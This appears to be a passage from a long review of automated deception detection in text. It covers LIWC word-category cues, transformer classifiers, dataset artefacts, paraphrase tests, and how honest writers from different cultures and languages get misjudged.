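Recent studies suggest that some false alarms come from the explanation methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that these methods, including LIME, can favor certain kinds of words or positions in the text, and that the usual faithfulness scores do not reveal this. The plain gradient method had the strongest bias. *ICE* tested gradient and attention methods by deleting words, and classed the explanations as misleading in 18 of 56 English set-ups. Most of these came from gradient methods that gave the greatest weight to function words at the start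 of sentences. Pronouns and articles are function words, so a method with this bias would seem to confirm LIWC findings whatever words the classifier relied on.

SHAP, a relative of LIME, also has mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested it on 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying features the edit had inserted, but at most 0.52 for features it had removed. Methods of this kind are useful for confirming a strong shortcut that someone already suspects, but they provide much weaker evidence that twenty ordinary words together produced a verdict.

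### Comparing all the errors

A researcher can also compare all of a model's errors with its correct verdicts, rather than study individual explanations. The best example is Loconte and colleagues' 2023 comparison, which used FLAN-T5, a model that was 79.3% accurate on their mix of opinions, memories and plans. They compared 26 features, including length, readability, emotional tone, references to oneself and to others, and LIWC's past, present and future focus. A reality monitoring score added words for perception, context and emotion, and subtracted words about thinking.

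The table gives the results for all four comparisons across the ten test rounds. The numbers in parentheses are Cohen's d.

| Groups compared | Rounds without a significant difference | Differences in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged truths and misjudged lies | 8 | Misjudged truths were easier to read (0.46) in one round and had higher reality monitoring scores (0.46) in another |
| Misjudged truths and recognized lies | 8 | Misjudged truths had higher reality monitoring scores in two rounds (0.34 in each) and more words for space, motion and time in one of them (0.42) |
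| Recognized truths and misjudged lies | 9 | Recognized truths had more words (0.46) and more syllables (0.46) |
| Recognized truths and recognized lies | 0 | Several features in every round, most consistently length, complexity and analytical style |

Loconte and colleagues conclude that the model misjudged lies written in the style of truths and truths written in the style of lies. The first row does not fit this conclusion very well. If it were right, misjudged truths and misjudged lies should differ about as much as correctly judged ones do, but in the opposite direction, with the misjudged truths usually shorter and simpler. Only one round showed a significant difference of this kind in readability, and none did in length. The misjudged statements may simply have had a style that gave the model little information.

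Group size is another possible reason. With about 100 errors of each kind per round and the correction for 26 features, a difference has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. With 380 recognized truths and 380 recognized lies, 0.23 is enough. The study was therefore much more likely to find differences among the correct verdicts, even if the differences among the errors were just as large. Pooling the errors from all ten rounds would lower the 0.44 threshold to about 0.14.

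Analyzing each kind of statement separately would also help. Memories averaged 255 words and plans averaged 50. True memories were longer than false ones, but true plans were shorter. These differences partly hide each other in a mixed test set.

### The same story in different words

An experiment can avoid comparing different people's statements by giving a classifier the same content in two wordings. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) did this as a control condition in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on people's accounts of real events and on accounts that others had invented from short summaries of those events, all cut to about 500 characters. It classified 78% of 505 new statements correctly.

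From these, the researchers selected the 262 statements that ModernBERT had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. They asked Llama 3.3, a language model, to paraphrase them while keeping the meaning, the approximate length and a natural style. The instructions did not mention lying. Llama produced 330 paraphrases, rewriting some statements more than once, and 308 were long enough to use.

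After this single rewrite, ModernBERT classified 35.4% of the lies as truthful and 0.8% of the truths as lies. That 0.8% is one statement, and with so few truths in the sample, the real rate could be as high as about 4%. ModernBERT's confidence in its original verdict fell by an average of 32 percentage points for the lies and 1 point for the truths. The rest of the study covers deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier, many of which succeeded.

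If Llama followed the instructions, the paraphrases told the same stories, so the wording alone must have changed the verdicts. This is stronger evidence than any LIME explanation, though it applies to wording as a whole and not to any one category.

Some of the drop would have occurred with any rewording, as Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge. They had picked statements with extreme scores, which are usually due partly to chance. If an odd phrase happened to raise a lie's score from 75% to 90%, a paraphrase will probably lack that phrase, and the score will fall back. This regression to the mean should also affect truths, which had passed the same 80% threshold, but their scores barely moved. Regression can account for the gap only if chance plays a much larger part in the scores of lies. Paraphrasing statements from the whole range of scores would settle this, because if regression is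 the cause, lies with unusually low scores should move up.

Pfründer and colleagues explain the one-way effect by analogy with the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. On this view, ModernBERT labels a statement a lie when it contains enough suspicious cues. A paraphrase removes many of these cues, so the model labels the statement truthful. To get a truthful statement labeled a lie, a paraphrase would have to add cues, which ordinary paraphrasing does not do.

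This describes the result well, but it doesn't explain why the classifier has this default. About half of the test statements were lies, and a model trained on similar data could just as well have learned to recognize signs of truth and call everything else a lie. The collection itself may explain the default. When Loconte and colleagues analyzed the same memories in 2023, the true accounts were more complex and more analytical in style, and the invented ones had more words about thinking. If Llama's paraphrases were also more complex and analytical than the originals, they would have become more like the true accounts, whatever they were about. This is only a guess, because Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of word categories does not cover the plain paraphrases.

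The experiment used one classifier and one collection of memories. Paraphrasing might have the opposite effect on a classifier trained on statements in which the liars wrote the more polished prose. The experiment also excluded every statement that ModernBERT had misclassified. If paraphrasing moves nearly every verdict toward "truthful", it would correct many verdicts that had wrongly labelled honest statements deceptive. It would also get many lies labelled truthful, so a corrected verdict would not prove that the paraphrase had removed the cause of the original error.

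### Changing one category at a time

A paraphrase changes pronouns, tense, articles and sentence length together. Ravuru and Srivastava came closer to isolating a single feature in their edits to sentence pairs and film reviews. They wrote a short piece of code to test for each suspected pattern, such as whether a sentence contains "never". One language model edited the text until the code returned "no", and another checked that the correct label still applied. For sentence pairs, they concluded that the model being tested used a pattern only if removing it lowered the probability of the suspected label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

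When the first sentence of a pair contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this combination. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that an edit cannot hold everything else constant. Their edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

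Their finding that no single word mattered in film reviews needs careful interpretation. An editor who has to keep a review positive will presumably replace "wonderful" with other praise, and the classifier's output should then stay the same even if it depends entirely on words of praise. For the same reason, replacing "will" with "shall" in a plan would test one word and not the future category. The edit has to remove the whole category:

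> We will meet at noon and will eat by the river.

> We are meeting at noon and are eating by the river.

Both sentences have eleven words, one pronoun and one article. The edit lowers the share of future words from 18% to zero. But it also raises the share of present-tense words by adding "are", and no wording avoids such side effects completely.

Each edited statement therefore needs a control version with about as many changes but the same number of future words, such as "We will gather at midday and will dine by the river." The effect of the category is then

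effect = average of (probability of a lie without future words − probability of a lie in the control version)

The control is needed because, in the experiment with ModernBERT, paraphrasing alone lowered confidence in the lies by 32 points. Without the control, a researcher who had a language model remove the pronouns from a set of statements could mistake the effect of paraphrasing for the effect of removing pronouns. A full test would both add and remove words from the category, and would use honest and invented statements about the same activities so that topic could not affect the comparison. It would also repeat the measurement on several trained copies of the classifier, since copies can disagree about statements near the cutoff.

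The test needs a manageable number of statements. If the effect varies between statements with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 200 statements would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points, and about 390 would be enough after correcting for 26 categories. Kleinberg and Verschuere's dataset of statements about future plans is public, and the best BERT model misclassified roughly 291 of the honest ones in each pass through the data. If removing the past-tense words from those statements lowered the predicted probability of a lie no more than the control edits did, the past tense could not be the reason BERT classified them as lies.

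## Why a category points to lying in one dataset and to truth in another

Editing the future plans could at most prove that past-tense verbs led BERT to call honest people liars in that one dataset. In another dataset, the same category may point the other way. The table compares seven categories across five sources. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) studied hotel reviews. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) converted 14 English datasets to a single format and correlated LIWC-22 categories with the labels in each. The other columns draw on Newman and colleagues' general equation, Hauch's pooled studies, and the plans that Ilias and colleagues analyzed.

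Each cell names the group that used the category more. A dash means that the category is missing from the results compared here.

| Category | Newman's equation | Hauch's pooled studies | Hotel reviews | 14 datasets | Future plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | truths | neither | lies | lies in 10 or 11, truths in 3 or 4 | neither |
| Third-person pronouns | truths | lies | – | lies in 10, truths in 2 | – |
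| Articles | – | neither | – | – | truths |
| Future focus | – | lies | lies | lies in 10, truths in 4 | truths |
| Exclamation marks | – | – | lies | – | lies |
| Leisure words | – | lies | lies | – | truths |
| Word count | – | truths | equal by design | truths in 10, lies in 4 | lies |

Five of the seven rows contain a contradiction. The other two are exclamation marks, for which only two sources give a direction, and articles, for which only the plans give one. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* found that Donald Trump's incorrect tweets were longer than his correct ones, which adds another case to the last row.

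The evidence is stronger for some cells of the table than for others. The hotel column relies on a classifier's weights, which can point in the opposite direction from the raw rates. Ott and colleagues confirm that the fake reviews contained more uses of "I", and Velutharambath and Klinger found more uses of both "I" and future words in the fake reviews in a version of the dataset twice as large. For leisure words and exclamation marks, the weights are the only evidence. The third-person counts for the 14 datasets cover "he" and "she" but not "they", and many of the correlations behind the counts are tiny.

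### Honest reviews from one website, fake ones from another

To be certain that their fake reviews were fake, Ott and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each to write them. The writers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, each reviewed one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The researchers asked them to imagine that they worked for the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favorable review. For the honest half, they chose 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, with a similar distribution of lengths.

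Three students who read 160 of the reviews were right between 53% and 62% of the time. The classifiers did much better:

| Input | Accuracy | Honest reviews recognized | Fake reviews recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 73.0% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| 80 LIWC categories | 76.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Single words | 88.4% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Single words and word pairs | 89.6% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
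| The same with LIWC added | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

"I" was among the strongest signs of a fake, the opposite of what the distancing account predicts. Ott and colleagues suggest that people writing fakes mentioned themselves often to seem as if they had been there.

That may be right, but the two groups of writers differed in more than honesty. The TripAdvisor reviewers wrote by choice and without pay. All of them had posted before, because the researchers had discarded 1,607 reviews by first-time reviewers, which they thought were more likely to be fake. The paid writers worked from a hotel's name and website and had at most half an hour. Practiced reviewers may have learned to describe the room instead of the trip, in which case they would use "I" less than novices, even honest ones.

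One of the 14 datasets helps to separate these explanations. Franco Salvetti and colleagues obtained both honest and fake reviews of hotels and electrical appliances from Mechanical Turk. The correlation between "I" and the label is only 0.06 in their dataset, compared with 0.33 in the separate hotel-review dataset. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but we would expect this drop if much of the pronoun difference came from comparing two websites.

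The usual safeguard could not have revealed this problem. Ott and colleagues always tested their classifiers on hotels absent from the training data, so a model could not rely on memorized facts about a hotel. But in every test, the honest reviews still came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from Mechanical Turk.

Nobody has measured how many points of the 89.6% depend on this difference in origin, but the table gives a hint. Single words beat the LIWC categories by 11.6 points on the hotel reviews but did slightly worse than LIWC on the future plans, where honest and deceptive writers came from the same pool. The hotel reviews evidently contained informative words that LIWC does not capture. "Chicago" and "Hilton" were among the strongest signs of a fake, since the paid writers had the hotel's name and website in front of them, while a guest posting on the hotel's own TripAdvisor page has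 little need to name the city. A regular reviewer who invented a stay could avoid these words and might easily pass as honest.

### What the instructions ask for

Instructions can create differences even when the same people write both the honest and the deceptive texts. In *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, Riccardo Loconte and Bennett Kleinberg compared people's true accounts with versions into which they had worked some lies. About two thirds of a typical deceptive version was still true, and its language differed very little from the original. Where the versions differed, pronouns were more common in the true accounts and words about thinking were more common in the deceptive ones. In the future plans, pronouns had been more common in lies, and in Hauch's pooled data, words about thinking had been more common in true texts.

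Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that their instruction to add details contributed to these differences. If so, a classifier trained on their data has partly learned how people respond to that instruction. Comparing two texts by the same person removes differences in personal style and background, but not the effect of an instruction that applies to only one of the texts.

The hotel reviews show a similar effect on emotion words. The fake reviews contained more positive and fewer negative emotion words than the honest five-star reviews, whereas in Hauch's data negative emotion words were more common in lies. Ott and colleagues attribute the difference to the assignment, which was to praise a hotel. People hired to damage a competitor would presumably write fakes with more negative and fewer positive emotion words.

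### Topic, genre and the choice of labels

Velutharambath and Klinger combined datasets containing 164,085 texts, including reviews, interviews, court testimony, opinion essays and messages from games. They tested more than 110 LIWC-22 categories and two readability formulas, but only 18 of these features had a correlation of at least 0.15 with the label in three or more datasets. A correlation of 0.15 is weak, since a rule based on a single feature with that correlation would be about 56% accurate.

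Counting only datasets where the correlation reaches 0.15, 15 of the 18 features go with truth in at least one dataset and with lies in at least one other. In the same datasets, future focus and "he" or "she" go only with lies, and LIWC's authenticity score goes only with truth, but each of these three reverses elsewhere. Future focus went with truth in the plans, and third-person pronouns did in Newman's equation. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* reports higher authenticity scores for lies in the plans and in a dataset of single sentences on any topic.

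The genre of the text explains some of these reversals, because LIWC counts a word the same way whatever its purpose in the text. A hotel review describes a stay that is over, so the writer has little reason to mention the future except to promise to return. The fake review that Ott and colleagues print as an example contains that promise twice. In a description of next week's plans, "will" is used to state the plans themselves, so a liar who writes a backstory instead will use it less.

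The link between length and lying also depends on genre. In two datasets of opinions, honest texts were longer (correlations of 0.22 and 0.25). On the radio quiz *Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!*, where panelists read one true and two invented news stories to a contestant, the invented ones were longer (0.21). A comic writer has good reason to elaborate on an invented story, while a student arguing for a view they don't hold may run out of things to say.

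Reversals also occur within a genre. Tommaso Fornaciari and colleagues assembled two datasets of book reviews, mostly from Amazon. In the first, released in 2014, they inferred which of 236 reviews were fake from a set of warning signs. The second, dated 2018, has 3,104 reviews. Its fakes include reviews for authors known to have solicited them, and paid writers supplied further reviews of both kinds. The correlations that Velutharambath and Klinger report for the two are strikingly different:

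| Category | More common in, 2014 dataset | More common in, 2018 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | truths (0.39) | lies (0.16) |
| All function words | truths (0.25) | lies (0.06) |
| Verbs | truths (0.16) | lies (0.26) |
| Long words | lies (0.21) | truths (0.24) |
| Analytical thinking score | lies (0.25) | truths (0.23) |
| Future focus | lies (0.17) | lies (0.20) |

The smaller dataset has a margin of error of about 0.13 on each correlation, far too small to explain the difference for "I". The subject matter is the same, so the most likely cause is how the researchers found and labelled the fakes. Reviews that look suspicious to a researcher may be a different kind of text from reviews that an author is known to have bought, and a classifier trained on either dataset would learn that dataset's definition of a fake.

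In some settings the correlations almost vanish. The online game Mafia assigns some players a deceptive role at random, and each text in the Mafia dataset contains everything one player wrote in one game, about 4,700 words on average. Random noise is small at that length, yet none of the 18 features has a correlation above 0.04. This may be partly because the labels mark the player's role, and a player in a deceptive role can write hundreds of sincere messages about the rules or the other players.

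Two papers can even report opposite correlations for the same dataset. Velutharambath and Klinger count eight datasets in which "I" correlates with lying and two in which it correlates with truth. One of the eight is DecOp, a set of 2,500 opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and cannabis, where their table gives a correlation of 0.3 between "I" and lying. A later paper with the same lead author, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, reports that "I" correlates with truth in DecOp. The later version is more plausible, because honest DecOp texts also have higher authenticity scores, and that score rises with the use of "I". The count would then be seven to three. The later paper also cites research in which lies contain fewer uses of "I" in some cultures and more in others.

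### Separating what people believe from what is true

Velutharambath and Klinger suspected that researchers owed much of their success at detecting lies to how they had collected their data. With the psychologist Kai Sassenberg, they tested this in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* by separating whether writers believed a claim from whether it was true. For example, someone who thought camels store water in their humps could lie by arguing, correctly, that the humps contain fat.

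The three datasets were built around 30 such questions. For the first, with 1,031 German texts, participants argued for a statement and afterwards reported whether they believed it. Arguing for a claim can make people believe it, in which case a lie would be labelled "truthful". For the other two, with 968 German and 804 English texts, participants looked at five pairs of opposing statements and picked the statement they believed most strongly. They confirmed their choice and gave a reason, then wrote one argument for the statement and one against it, in random order. Participants were told that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum.

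None of the features tested, including LIWC categories, readability and sentiment, correlated significantly with deception in any of the three datasets. In the same analysis of four older English datasets, some features correlated significantly with deception in each, but all the correlations were weak and the set of useful features changed from one dataset to the next. Lies had a more varied vocabulary than truthful texts in three of those four datasets, the reverse of what Hauch had found.

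The absence of significant correlations is better evidence against strong cues than against weak ones. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 features and 804 texts, a correlation would have to reach about 0.12 to be significant. Most of the correlations Ilias and colleagues found in the future plans are no larger than that, so the tests could have missed cues of similar strength. In the two later datasets, each participant wrote both an honest and a deceptive text, but the reported correlations don't account for this pairing. Comparing each person's two texts would have filtered out differences in personal style.

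The classifiers provide separate evidence, because they can combine cues too weak to be significant alone. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are lies) with recall (the share of lies that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each score is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for honest texts. On balanced data, random guessing scores about 0.50 and calling every text a lie scores 0.33. Each classifier was tested on topics absent from its training data. On the first German dataset every model scored below random guessing, and on the other two the models scored close to it. On DecOp, a trained language model and the models using word features all scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

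Language models given only instructions did no better on the new datasets. Their best scores were between 0.53 and 0.57 with every prompt except one, which led a model to call nearly everything deceptive. Larger models from 2024, including GPT-4o, did not score substantially higher.

The researchers had also asked the models for reasons, and they sorted the explanations that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave for its errors. When it called an honest text deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science, even though the researchers had told it in the prompt that authors can hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than accuracy. A model that treats factual errors as lies may therefore label a person deceptive for sincerely repeating a popular myth.

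*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* attributes the missing cues to the separation of belief from fact. DecOp is a problem for this explanation because its labels also depend on belief, since participants wrote for and against their own views, yet its cues were the strongest of all. The new datasets differ from DecOp in the assignment. Every participant had to persuade a stranger about a matter such as camels or chewing gum in Singapore, and an honest writer doing that has little reason to say "I". DecOp participants giving their real opinion on euthanasia may well write about themselves, and may find it hard to do so convincingly when arguing for the opposite view.

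The researchers similarly suggest in their discussion that persuasive writing may make liars and debaters hard to tell apart. One could test this directly by asking people to write about euthanasia and about camels, with and without an instruction to persuade. If the cues disappeared whenever participants had to persuade, the cues would come from one kind of writing about opinions, not from lying.

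### The case that some cues recur

Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-independent deception*, are more optimistic. They object that many earlier datasets come from laboratories, where people have little reason to lie, and that datasets of real attacks usually cover only one kind of attack. They gathered fake product reviews, fraudulent job advertisements, phishing emails, false political statements and fake news, along with legitimate texts of each type. They removed traces of how the texts had been collected, such as email headers and the names of news sources.

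For each type, Verma and colleagues kept the features that helped a classifier most. Seventeen features were kept for all five types, including "the", "and" and "of", personal pronouns, and modal verbs such as "will" and "may". They take this overlap as a sign that the types share a language of deceptive or persuasive writing.

The overlap is real, but this method selects features by how well they separate deceptive from honest texts, regardless of which of the two they indicate. If "the" were a sign of fraud in job advertisements and of honesty in emails, it would still be selected in both. The 17 features could therefore include many that point in opposite directions in different datasets. They are also among the most frequent elements of English, which makes them among the easiest to measure precisely in any text.

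In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues used language models to look for shared signals. They trained 100 models on all five types together, with randomly chosen settings, and tested whether the models that did well on one type also did well on the others. The correlation was positive for nine of the ten pairs of types, and five correlations were significant. They call this strong support for universal signals. But the settings included the learning rate, which varied tenfold, and a badly chosen learning rate can harm a model's performance on every task. Performance on five unrelated tasks could be correlated for that reason alone.

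The most direct test was to train a model on one type and test it on another. Ten of the 20 combinations did better than a coin flip and eight did worse. Models trained on fake news did better than a coin flip on all four other types, possibly because that dataset was larger.

Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the comparison uses F1 for the deceptive texts only. If q is the share of deceptive texts, then

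F1 of a coin flip = q ÷ (0.5 + q)

F1 of calling everything deceptive = 2q ÷ (1 + q)

Phishing makes up 40% of the emails, so a coin flip gets an F1 score of 0.44 and a model that labels every email phishing gets 0.57. A model can therefore score above or below a coin flip just because it labels many or few emails as phishing. Measuring how often a model rates a phishing email as more suspicious than a legitimate one would avoid this problem.

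There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that cues recur when people face the same kind of task. DecOp resembles an earlier dataset in which Americans and Indians wrote for and against their own views on abortion and the death penalty, and also described a friend. In the table by Velutharambath and Klinger, 15 of the 18 features correlate with deception in the same direction in both datasets. Two of the other three have a correlation of zero in one dataset, and the last is the disputed "I". The good results on DecOp also came from topics that were not in the models' training data. Defending an opinion one does not hold apparently affects wording in a fairly stable way, at least among people who do it for a study.

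### What a reversal does to accuracy

The stronger a cue is, the more errors it causes when its direction reverses in another dataset. In the 2014 book reviews, "I" has a correlation of 0.39 with truth, and a rule that treats frequent use of "I" as honest would be about 66% accurate. In the hotel reviews, "I" has a correlation of 0.33 with lying. The same rule would be about 36% accurate there, even with a cutoff adjusted to the new reviews, because it would classify liars who often use "I" as honest and honest guests who rarely use it as liars.

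Most classifiers use many cues, and only some of them reverse. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to k independent cues that each differ by d between lies and truths. If m of the cues reverse in the new data,

accuracy = Φ(d × (k − 2m) ÷ (2 × √k))

If a classifier uses five cues, each with an effect size of 0.26, its accuracy is 61% when none of them reverses direction in new data, 57% when one does, 52% when two do and 48% when three do. Accuracy near 50% on new data can therefore mean that the cues have disappeared or that they are still there but cancel out. If they cancel out, retraining on the new data could restore the accuracy.

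Velutharambath and Klinger measured transfer between real datasets by training RoBERTa on each of the 14 and testing it on all of them. For most datasets, the model trained on the same dataset did best. In three cases, a model trained on a different dataset scored higher, but only by about 0.04.

The scores are again F1 for deceptive texts, which makes some of them look better than they are. A model trained on the Mechanical Turk reviews scored 0.66 on the hotel reviews, but calling every hotel review fake would score 0.67. A model trained on the hotel reviews scored 0.76 on the Mechanical Turk reviews. Velutharambath and Klinger report that 451 of the 1,492 Mechanical Turk reviews are fake in a table, but 1,041 in the text. Calling every review fake would score 0.46 if the table is right, which would mean the model transferred well, but 0.82 if the text is right, which would mean the model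 did worse than that.

Accuracy can also mislead. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 77% on the Mafia texts and 95% on messages from the strategy game Diplomacy, but its F1 was zero on both because it found no lies. The accuracies match the share of honest texts in each dataset.

In these tests, reversed categories did not always go with failed transfer. Velutharambath and Klinger report that models transferred comparatively well between the two sets of opinions, as their matching correlations would suggest, but also between the two sets of book reviews, which disagree on the direction of ten of the 18 features. The book review datasets share 62 reviews, a quarter of the smaller set, so a model may have been tested partly on reviews it was trained on. RoBERTa also processes individual words in context, so it may have used something in the book reviews that LIWC does not count. Repeating the test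 without the shared reviews would help to distinguish these explanations.

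## Whose honest statements are misjudged

A classifier usually has no record of how a person normally writes. It compares each statement with those in its training data, so it is more likely to label an honest statement deceptive when the writer's everyday vocabulary resembles that of the liars in that data.

To see how much this can matter, take the five independent cues from earlier, whose combined distance D of 0.58 standard deviations leads to false positives for 39% of honest statements. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for a share s of the variation in the classifier's score. If a person's usual score is b standard deviations closer to "deceptive" than the average person's,

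chance of a false positive = Φ((b − D ÷ 2) ÷ √(1 − s))

The table uses an s of one half. "Typical distance" means one standard deviation of the differences between people.

| Person's usual score | Honest statements called lies | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| A typical distance toward "truthful" | 8% | 28% |
| Average | 34% | 66% |
| A typical distance toward "deceptive" | 72% | 92% |

The overall rate of 39% is therefore an average over people with very different risks. Because these differences persist from one statement to the next, asking for a second statement helps less than it would if the two results were independent. The classifier calls both statements lies for 23% of honest people, compared with 15% if the results were independent.

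People may also differ in how lying changes their words, so a cue can reverse between people just as it does between datasets.

### Men, women and native speakers

In interviews, for example, a baseline can count against honest speakers. *Linguistic Cues to Deception and Perceived Deception in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) analyzed a lying game with 340 native speakers of American English or Mandarin, all speaking English. Each gave false answers to a random half of 24 biographical questions, such as what their mother's job was, while a partner tried to spot the lies.

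Women used more articles when lying than when telling the truth. Men showed no significant difference, but they used more articles than women overall. A classifier trained on everyone could learn from the women that articles suggest lying, and would then be more likely to label honest men as liars. Words about power could cause the same problem for native Mandarin speakers. They used these words more than native English speakers did, but only the English speakers used significantly more of them when lying.

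Levitan and colleagues do not report error rates by group, so it isn't clear whether their classifier made these mistakes. They also did not directly test the difference between groups, and a cue can be significant in one group but not in another even if it is almost equally strong in both.

To test whether a classifier benefits from knowing who is speaking, the researchers added gender, native language and personality scores to the LIWC categories. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.5% on first answers but fell from 72.8% to 71.9% on complete exchanges, which include follow-up questions. With about 2,600 test answers, both changes could be due to chance.

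### When lying changes "I" in opposite directions

*Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) studied 320 people recruited through community and religious centers in North West England. They were split equally into Black African, South Asian, White European (mostly Polish) and White British groups, and all but the White British participants were immigrants. Each person wrote one true and one false text in English, about either experiences or opinions.

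Compared with their own true texts, Black African participants used first-person pronouns most when lying, and White British participants used them least. Taylor and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research on individualist and collectivist cultures. They argue that liars from individualist cultures distance themselves from the lie, while liars from collectivist cultures protect family and friends by keeping the story about themselves. The article twice calls the Black African group "North African", but its members came from countries such as Zimbabwe, Ghana and Nigeria.

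The effect is small. The correlation between cultural group and the change in first-person pronouns was 0.15 for lies about experiences and almost zero for lies about opinions. Some cues did not depend on culture. In every group, true texts tended to be longer than false ones (an average of 157 words compared with 139), and liars used more positive emotion words.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that investigators who treat "I" as a sign of honesty should treat it as a sign of lying when the suspect is "North African". But a correlation of 0.15 is far too weak to support a rule about individuals. Reversing the rule would shift the misjudgments from honest Black African speakers who seldom say "I" to those who say it often.

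Taylor and colleagues also compared each person's lie with the same person's true text, which removes differences in how people normally write. A classifier that sees only one statement can't do this, and those differences may well be larger than the differences between lies and true statements. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 study in which the psychologist Sharon Leal and colleagues interviewed British, Chinese and Arab participants. The cultures differed from each other more than liars differed from truth-tellers.

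### The same essays from the United States and India

Papantoniou and colleagues analyzed eleven datasets from six countries. The most useful comparison is between the American and Indian essays mentioned earlier, because both groups wrote in English about the same topics, such as abortion. Fifteen linguistic features differed significantly between true and false texts in the American essays, but only three did in the Indian ones. First-person pronouns were associated with honesty in the American essays but not significantly in the Indian ones.

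Papantoniou and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on these features for each country. The American one was about 70% accurate and the Indian one 54%. Their precision and recall figures imply that the American classifier called about 22% of honest essays lies, and the Indian one about 51%. Each test set contained only about 60 honest essays, but the gap is more than three times its standard error. The result does not show how an American classifier would treat Indian writers, because each classifier was tested on essays from the country it was trained on.

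They suggest that Indians may express deception differently, or that people writing in a second language may have fewer ways to vary their wording and so write much the same whether or not they are lying. Poor spelling does not seem to be the reason, since correcting it made little difference.

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea collected these essays, along with Spanish ones from Mexico. In *Cross-cultural Deception Detection* (2014), they trained classifiers on essays from one country and tested them on essays from another. They used LIWC's English and Spanish dictionaries, which share categories. Papantoniou and colleagues later repeated the test with a version of BERT trained on many languages.

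| Trained on essays from | Tested on essays from | Accuracy with LIWC | Accuracy with multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | India | 55% | 60% |
| United States | Mexico | 61% | 70% |
| India | United States | 53% | 68% |
| India | Mexico | 55% | 67% |

When trained and tested in the same country, the LIWC classifiers were right on 64% of the Indian essays and nearly 70% of the American ones. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 17 points when they were tested on essays from the other country. On American essays about the death penalty, the classifier trained in India was only 39% accurate, far enough below chance to suggest that some of its cues had reversed. Sharing a language didn't help much, since both methods trained on American essays did better on the Mexican essays than on the Indian ones.

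These figures are accuracies, so we can't tell from them how many of the errors were honest people called liars. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea also list "I" among the strongest signs of honesty in both the United States and India, which conflicts with the later analysis. But in their paper, "I" and three other categories each have the same score in both countries, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

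Culture matters less here than the writing task. Papantoniou and colleagues found that multilingual BERT classified 68% of the American essays correctly when trained on the Indian essays, but only 51% when trained on other American texts, mostly reviews. An honest person may therefore be more likely to be misjudged by a classifier trained on another kind of text than by one trained on texts from another country.

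### Pronouns and articles in other languages

Spanish speakers often leave out "yo", the word for "I", because the verb already shows who is speaking. "I am a nurse and I have the night shift" contains two "I"s in ten words, or 20%. The Spanish version, "Soy enfermera y tengo turno de noche", contains no "yo", so a program that counts only pronouns would report zero. LIWC's Spanish dictionary counts "soy" (I am) and "tengo" (I have) as references to the self, which gives two in seven words, or 29%. If an analyst applied an English cutoff to either Spanish figure, the result would reflect Spanish grammar and not whether the speaker was honest.

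First-person singular pronouns can still signal honesty in a language whose speakers often omit them, if the classifier is trained on that language. Romanian is one such language, and Papantoniou and colleagues found that these pronouns were a sign of honesty in Romanian essays. They did not find the same cue in the Mexican essays, but this is weak evidence that it is absent there, because they had no tool for identifying Spanish pronouns and relied on translated word lists.

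Russian and Polish have no articles, so their speakers often leave out "a" and "the" when writing English. In the study of future plans, articles were slightly more common in honest statements, so a classifier trained on those plans could treat an honest Polish writer's missing articles as a sign of lying.

No published study appears to have measured how often a word-category classifier labels honest non-native writers as liars, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* cites research suggesting that people speaking a second language give simpler, less detailed accounts, which can resemble lies. But *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* compared British speakers with South Asians interviewed in their first or second language, and the language of the interview had no significant overall effect on the number of details. Truth-tellers gave an average of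 67 details about the event and liars 24. However, LIWC counts words in categories rather than details, and someone can describe an event fully while using few articles.

Human judges are not a reliable safeguard against classifier errors. According to *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*, people tend to judge non-native speakers as lying even when they are telling the truth, possibly because of stereotypes about accents. If an investigator and a classifier both doubt an honest non-native speaker, they may agree only because both misread the speaker's English.

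### A model of one person

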